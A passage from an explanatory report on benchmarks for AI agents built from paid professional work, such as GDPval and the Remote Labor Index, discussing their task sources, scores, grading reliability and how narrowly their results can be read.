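More recent work hasn't filled these gaps. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for agents, notes that usage research focuses on US-based platforms and that there is little evidence about which environments agents access. Even a benchmark that represents current work well could become outdated, because demand is changing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reported that clients were combining tasks in new ways and that AI-related projects had larger budgets.

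### Tests based on professional work

Some developers start from work that people do for pay. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared three such tests for the research organisation Epoch AI. The table has their February figures for GDPval and APEX-Agents, together with a newer result for the third test, the Remote Labor Index:

| Test | Where the tasks come from | Average human time | Best score |
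|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts in 44 occupations wrote them | 7 hours | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote them | 2 hours | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers had completed them for clients | 29 hours | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

For GDPval, OpenAI chose the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output, identified 44 largely digital occupations in them, and had experts write 30 tasks for each occupation. Other experts grade the AI's work by comparing it with a professional's, not by using a fixed answer key. They preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60% of cases and called it a tie in 14%, for a combined 74%.

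More than half of the GDPval tasks need research on the live web, so GDPval is closer to web data analysis than the other two benchmarks. In one task, the agent prepares a price quote for medical equipment from a spreadsheet, following World Health Organization standards that it has to find online. But Brand and Burnham point out that the instructions and files include only what the task requires. An employee would also have to work out which files matter and ask what the client wants. About 5% of the tasks have become dated in a way that may make them easier. For example, an agent asked to forecast the first half of 2025 can now look up what happened.

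Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index* has 240 projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork, with a median project time of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and pass the agent's work if they think a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

Scale AI developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) reports that the best score rose from 2.5% at the index's release to 15.8%, or from about 6 projects to 38. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

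Better models are only part of the reason for this rise. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project and, according to Brand and Burnham, one hour. The newest had up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 (or $150 for Fable 5) and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety doesn't report how well the older models would do under the same conditions.

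Scale AI reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but as on WebDS, agreement can be high simply because most attempts fail. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²).

An automated judge was much less accurate than the evaluators. The Center for AI Safety calibrated the judge on older models, for which its average score was about right. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% instead of 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8% instead of 8.3%. Spotting a fault can require opening a 3D model in the right program, and the judge was no better at this than the agents it graded.

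The index is realistic because clients paid for every project, but it doesn't represent remote work in general. It draws on 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes projects that involve direct contact with the client. Evaluators must also be able to judge the result by looking or listening, so the index contains a lot of video, design and 3D modelling. An agent that fails most of these projects could still be good at web data analysis, and some of the early successes were in report writing and data retrieval.

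Success on METR's software and research tasks falls as the tasks take humans longer, but success on the index doesn't. In more varied work, the kind of task seems to matter more than its length. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music.

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, though at different settings. Both tests are based on professional work, so that fact alone is a poor guide to how well an agent will do. The tests differ in media, length and grading, any of which could account for much of the gap.

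AutomationBench has newer scores. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists it under professional work but doesn't describe the tasks, so the scores can't show how well it represents such work. They can be compared with the same models' scores on BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts:

| Model | BrowseComp | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | 26.9% |
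| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 18.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% | 17.4% |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, but their scores differ by 4 points on BrowseComp and 24 on AutomationBench. A buyer who saw only the BrowseComp scores would have little idea how much the models differ on AutomationBench.

### Narrow tests and narrow claims

A benchmark can be useful without representing all work. Someone who wants an agent to compare prices needs a test of product searches, and adding legal tasks would make the score less informative for that purpose. WebDS would probably have low coverage of the 23 job families, but an analyst may learn more from it than from a broader test. Huang and colleagues make this kind of argument for GTA, which they restrict to questions that combine information from several pages, leaving forms and purchases to benchmarks such as WebArena.

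This defence works only if people make equally narrow claims about the scores, but they often make broader ones. Huang and colleagues also conclude that GTA's tasks best balance realism with depth of reasoning, although raters judged them the least realistic of the three sets. Brand and Burnham say that the Remote Labor Index and GDPval cover much less than their names imply.

Developers could make narrow tests more useful by publishing success rates for each type of task, because users could then weight them by their own needs. Suppose that an agent completes 95% of navigation tasks, 70% of summaries and 30% of data analyses:

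| Mix of navigation, summaries and data analysis | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
| Navigation benchmark: 90%, 10%, 0% | 92.5% |
| General user: 50%, 30%, 20% | 74.5% |
| Data analyst: 10%, 20%, 70% | 44.5% |

The agent is the same in every row, and its benchmark score is correct for the tasks in the benchmark. But the analyst can't calculate the 44.5% from the navigation benchmark, because it has no data analysis tasks from which to get the 30%.
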